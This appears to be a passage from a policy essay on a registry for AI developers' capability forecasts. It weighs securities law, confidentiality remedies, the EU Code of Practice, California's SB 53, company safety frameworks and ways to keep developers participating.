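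Securities law is therefore a good reason to postpone a forecast for some months around an offering, but a weak reason to refuse to make any afterwards. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the 1995 protection is available for its later forecasts unless they are connected with the offering. Lawyers might argue over whether an expected benchmark score legally counts as forward-looking, since the definition mentions finances and product plans but not technical tests. The protection also doesn't prevent the SEC from taking action. Still, listed companies forecast their earnings every quarter under these rules, and an unexpected fall in profit usually matters more to shareholders than a missed forecast of a mathematics score.

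Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a publicly traded developer may not give important information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. It can give a forecast to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential, but the auditor's staff mustn't trade on it. The registry should open sealed entries outside trading hours, at a time it has announced in advance.

### Costs and remedies

Auditors have already shown they can handle secrets from several rivals at once. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence about whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where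 noted, METR knew of no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Since Anthropic took part, the heavy cuts in November probably had more to do with the subject, the causes of fast progress, than with a general dislike of outside scrutiny.

Auditors may not see everything. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive from METR, and the interviews excluded some topics. Each remedy below also has a drawback for the people a registry is meant to serve. Delay is the easiest to accept if the entry's existence is public from the start, as it is when a clinical trial's sponsor gets permission to postpone its results.

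| Cost to the developer | Remedy | Accountability given up |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals compare loss with computing power and learn how good its methods are | Sealed entry for both figures, opened about a year after release | The public gets no early warning from the loss, and researchers wait to check the method |
| Rivals learn its launch date and the product's strengths | Coarse bands, such as a half-year for the date and ten points for a score | A miss inside the band doesn't show, and the score says less about precision |
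| Rivals learn what is speeding up its research | Disclosure of the reasoning to auditors only; the forecast itself stays public | Outsiders can see whether the forecast was right but not whether the method was sound |
| Its forecast feeds hype or makes it look reckless | A probability, printed next to its past scores | None, but this does little about headlines on the day |
| Attackers learn which capability is coming, or which model to steal | Public probability with a vague date; test tasks go only to an auditor and a government agency | The public has to trust others to judge whether the tasks were suitable |
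| Senior staff lose time | A short list of forecasts, with an exemption for small developers | The record grows more slowly and misses surprises from small developers |
| Competition authorities suspect collusion | Each developer files alone, and the auditor shows rivals nothing before the opening date | The industry's average forecast comes out late |
| Investors sue over a forecast made around a first share offering | Delayed release until the quiet period ends, with a sealed entry filed on time | Investors buy their first shares without seeing the forecast |

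## Who asks for such forecasts now, and would a voluntary registry last?

The European Union already has something close to a sealed registry. AI companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and they send the estimate to a regulator, but the public doesn't see it. Neither California's main AI safety law nor the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul require such an estimate. Several researchers want stronger requirements than any of these, and they differ mainly over what should happen to a developer that forecasts badly.

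### What researchers have proposed

Belfield wants companies to state the expected capability level along with the planned computing power, dataset size and run length, so that outsiders can check the figures against one another using the proportions that scaling laws imply. If the figures are consistent, outsiders can have more confidence in all of them, and if they aren't, a government knows what to ask about.

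For example, a developer might say that it will train for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations. If it registers a budget of 10^26, either most of the chips will be doing something else or the run is larger than it admits. The check works less well for capability. A developer that expects a big improvement from a small run can point to better post-training, and readers can't tell from the other figures whether that is plausible.

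Belfield leaves open who should see the expected capability level, because he thinks its commercial sensitivity has to be weighed against the benefit to the public. For security measures, he suggests that a company say publicly whether they are good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to a trusted body such as its home government.

In the exercise Chan proposes for finished models, a regulator could ask a developer for dozens of predictions in one sitting, whereas a registry would collect only a handful of results a year. He suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of independent people who know little more than the model's size and training compute. If the developer predicts poorly, the regulator might trust its safety claims less and, depending on how much harm the model could do, ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release until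 the developer predicts better.

If the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, forecasts will be biased upward. One of Chan's remedies is to grade the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself. Grading the reasoning takes expert time, but a registry could do it too, since two developers may reach the same 10% forecast in very different ways.

The consequences in *Certified Safe* are much harsher. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations would need a federal agency's permission to start training, under a system modelled on aircraft certification. The developer would have to justify its benchmark predictions with data and arguments, and the agency would probably refuse permission if it couldn't confirm that the predictions were reasonable. If the checkpoints suggested that the model would be much more capable than predicted, the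 developer would need stronger safeguards. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency could order a pause.

Under this scheme, both kinds of error cost the developer money. A forecast that is too high commits it to safeguards it doesn't need, and one that is too low risks a pause. But the two costs may be very unequal. If each point too low costs ten times as much as each point too high, the developer minimizes its expected cost by submitting a forecast that it thinks has about a 91% chance of being too high. That may suit an agency that wants strong safeguards, but it would be bad for a registry meant to show what developers really expect.

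### The duty in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under its chapter on serious risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories divide these risks into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must provide "estimates of timelines" for when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

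The estimate is part of the company's safety framework. Signatories give the European AI Office access to the unredacted framework, and to every update, within five business days of approval. They also reassess the framework at least once a year, and number and date each new version. The AI Office should therefore end up with a dated series of forecasts that no company can change unnoticed.

These forecasts would be hard to score, though. They concern dates, so they don't show what a company expects of the model it is about to train. A company can also give a range without a probability. If it writes "2027 to 2029" and passes the tier in 2028, it is right whether it was 60% or 99% sure.

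A distribution would be much more useful. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of passing the tier by June 2027, 50% by the end of that year and 80% by the end of 2028. If it passes in March 2027, its Brier scores for the three dates are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. The AI Office could calculate this in a minute, but the chapter makes no provision for it.

Past accuracy does matter elsewhere in the chapter. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company's models had reached new tiers an average of six months earlier than forecast, the AI Office could reasonably ask the company to have its next safeguards ready six months early.

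Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. In it, they describe in general terms the techniques they intend to use over the next six months and how their future models may differ in capabilities. This is closer to a forecast of a particular model. But saying how models "may differ" commits the company to very little, and under the Code, information about future plans is subject to change.

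Companies don't have to publish the estimates. They publish a summary of their framework only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but gives no date or probability for reaching the next tier.

The European Commission has discussed with signatories how to make the estimates, including by combining different companies' forecasts into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This would protect each company's plans, and the average may well be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. But no company's reputation suffers when an average turns out wrong. The Code also lets companies take combined forecasts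 into account in their own estimates, so they could all end up making the same mistake. The AI Office could reduce this risk by collecting every company's estimate before showing anyone the average.

The next meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with monitoring models after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Under the Code, companies are expected to use such monitoring to improve their timelines.

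It is unclear who would check the old estimates. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a technical foresight unit. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so a very small team could score every estimate.

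### Seoul and California

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, including "as appropriate, before and during training", in the wording Belfield quotes. By METR's count, four more have joined since. Assessing a model's risks before training requires some forecast about the model, but the promise doesn't oblige companies to write that forecast down, and "as appropriate" gives them a lot of discretion over when to assess.

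The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They are supposed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the information they can't publish. A developer could cite this passage to justify either publishing its forecasts or sealing them.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The passage that METR quotes requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but not to estimate when a model will cross one.

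The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. As under securities law, a developer should therefore not be liable for an honest forecast that turns out wrong, but could be liable for one that its own engineers didn't believe. This should make published probabilities more credible.

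Senate Bill 53 handles redactions better than Anthropic did in METR's report on Anthropic's research. Developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish under the law, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

### What the companies' own frameworks contain

OpenAI's framework partly sets out how to resolve a forecast. The company decides in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, then considers other evidence before making a judgement. But OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is prudent, but it makes forecasts harder to score. If OpenAI had forecast a 10% chance of crossing, the judge would need to know whether treating a model this way as a precaution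 counts as a crossing. A registry entry should have separate forecasts for whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the developer can't rule that out.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Each threshold implies a forecast that a model below it will not reach that level before the next assessment. The framework describes these thresholds without giving a probability that outsiders could score. If a model sets off an alert but turns out to be far from the dangerous level, Google may move the threshold. That is sensible, but a registry would keep the old threshold on record so that people could see how far off it had been.

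Until 2026, Anthropic's policy required staff to forecast informally, during testing, how likely a model's results were to improve before the next full round of tests through more training and better ways of drawing out its abilities. These forecasts would have been a good start for a registry if the policy had also required them to be numerical and published.

The training-compute forecast in METR's template policy would at least be numerical. If a developer forecast that exceeding the thresholds would take 4 × 10^26 operations, and its next run used 2 × 10^26, it would in effect have predicted that the next model would stay below the thresholds.

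Outsiders already grade companies' frameworks without needing permission. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and reasons, on criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. These grades cover what companies promise to do, and with a registry the same graders could also mark how well each company had understood its models.

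### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

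The pledge lasted a little under two and a half years, which is too short for a developer to build a useful forecasting record. One abandoned promise is weak evidence about how long others will last, and a pause is a far greater burden than a forecast. But competition was the reason for the change, and it could also give a developer a reason to stop forecasting.

The new policy introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work and commits to grading its own progress. Because these are goals rather than forecasts, a good grade would be weak evidence of how well Anthropic can predict what a model will do.

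A roadmap would be more informative alongside a forecast. Suppose a company planned to finish a security upgrade in December 2027 and gave a 30% chance that one of its models would need it by June of that year. Readers could see that the upgrade might come six months too late, and ask what the company would do in that case.

### Witnesses inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

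These evaluators would be well placed to witness forecasts. Before a training run started, an evaluator could take a copy of the developer's forecast, publish its hash and record when the run began. This should be practical, since Anthropic has already shown METR forecasts for a future model. An evaluator with access to planning documents could also notice if the forecast meant for the registry was more flattering than the one the engineers were using, which an auditor who only receives files would probably miss.

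Like any auditor, the evaluator would need a guaranteed right to publish, not just permission to see forecasts. The EU Code offers a useful precedent in its provision for independent evaluators to test models after release. Companies can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

Independence may be harder to guarantee. Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator who works in the company's offices, on its computers, and hopes to be invited back might find it awkward to report that the company's forecasts were poor. Paying evaluators from a shared fund and rotating them between companies would help.

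### Why developers might leave

The best argument for a voluntary registry is that little depends on it yet. Early forecasts will often be bad, and it is better to find out why before a regulator uses them to decide whether training can go ahead. Chan suggests that developers could try low-stakes prediction exercises internally while running their usual tests. These exercises would take little extra work, and developers would learn something useful from them even if the registry later closed.

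Voluntary practices can also become law, since legislators find it easier to require something that companies already know how to do. The first company safety policy dates from September 2023, according to METR, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. By then the EU Code and Senate Bill 53 had made such documents part of how large developers comply with the law.

The main objection to a voluntary registry is that developers can leave when they expect to look bad. Companies that stopped giving earnings guidance tended to be the ones with poor results, and most clinical trials were not reported on time even when the law required it. OpenAI's 2023 plan to register predictions across many capabilities has had no prominent public follow-up.

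How many developers would leave a registry depends on how people interpret a missing entry. Suppose five developers know roughly how well they forecast compared with a trend line, and would score 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 (higher is better). If nobody minds when a developer doesn't publish forecasts, the two with negative scores leave, and the average rises from 0.06 to 0.2. The developer with 0.1 was above average but is now last, so it may leave too.

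If readers were suspicious of developers that left, the opposite would happen. If the developer with −0.1 left, readers would group it with the one at −0.2 and assume that both were at about −0.15, so it would do better by staying. Only the worst forecaster would lose nothing by leaving.

Real audiences would probably penalize some missing forecasts and overlook others. Investors marked down the shares of companies that announced they would stop giving earnings guidance, but most people choosing a chatbot won't know whether its developer registers forecasts. Developers can also give respectable reasons for withholding a forecast, such as security, which makes it harder to treat every missing forecast as an admission that the developer has something to hide.

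### What would keep them in

Developers would have less reason to leave if they all joined at once. A developer that is the only one to disclose its forecasts gives its rivals information and gets none back. Google similarly argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. The leading developers could sign an agreement that takes effect once, for example, five of the six largest have signed. Each would still write and file its own forecasts, to avoid trouble with competition law. A company could still refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU Code in July 2025.

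An outside holder could stop a developer from escaping its existing forecasts by leaving the registry. The contract should let the holder score and publish those forecasts even after the developer leaves. It should also include a notice period, so that a departing developer has to register forecasts for its next large model before leaving. Developers will usually know that a forecast is likely to miss before the public does, and without a notice period they could leave before the miss became public.

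Buyers could discourage developers from leaving the registry by requiring registered forecasts, as medical journals did with trials. A government department or a bank would only need to check that the entries existed and that no results were overdue, without having to understand the scores. The requirement would be most effective if several large buyers adopted it together, since a developer might turn down a single buyer that insisted on it.

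Insurers would also have a reason to care about accuracy. Suppose an insurer thinks a model that crosses a cyberattack threshold has a 10% chance of leading to a $500 million claim. If the developer puts the chance of crossing at 5%, the expected cost is $2.5 million. If the developer's record suggests that such events happen three times as often as it forecasts, the expected cost is $7.5 million, and the insurer would want about $5 million more in premiums. However, a record good enough to support that calculation would take many years to build, so buyers could act much sooner than insurers.

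The EU may have the easiest route to a lasting registry. Signatories can leave the Code, but they would still have to show compliance with the AI Act in another way, so they would gain less by leaving. The AI Office could ask them to attach probabilities to the timelines they already send, then score the forecasts. Confidentiality rules might stop it from publishing each company's score, in which case the sanction would be closer scrutiny from the regulator rather than public embarrassment.
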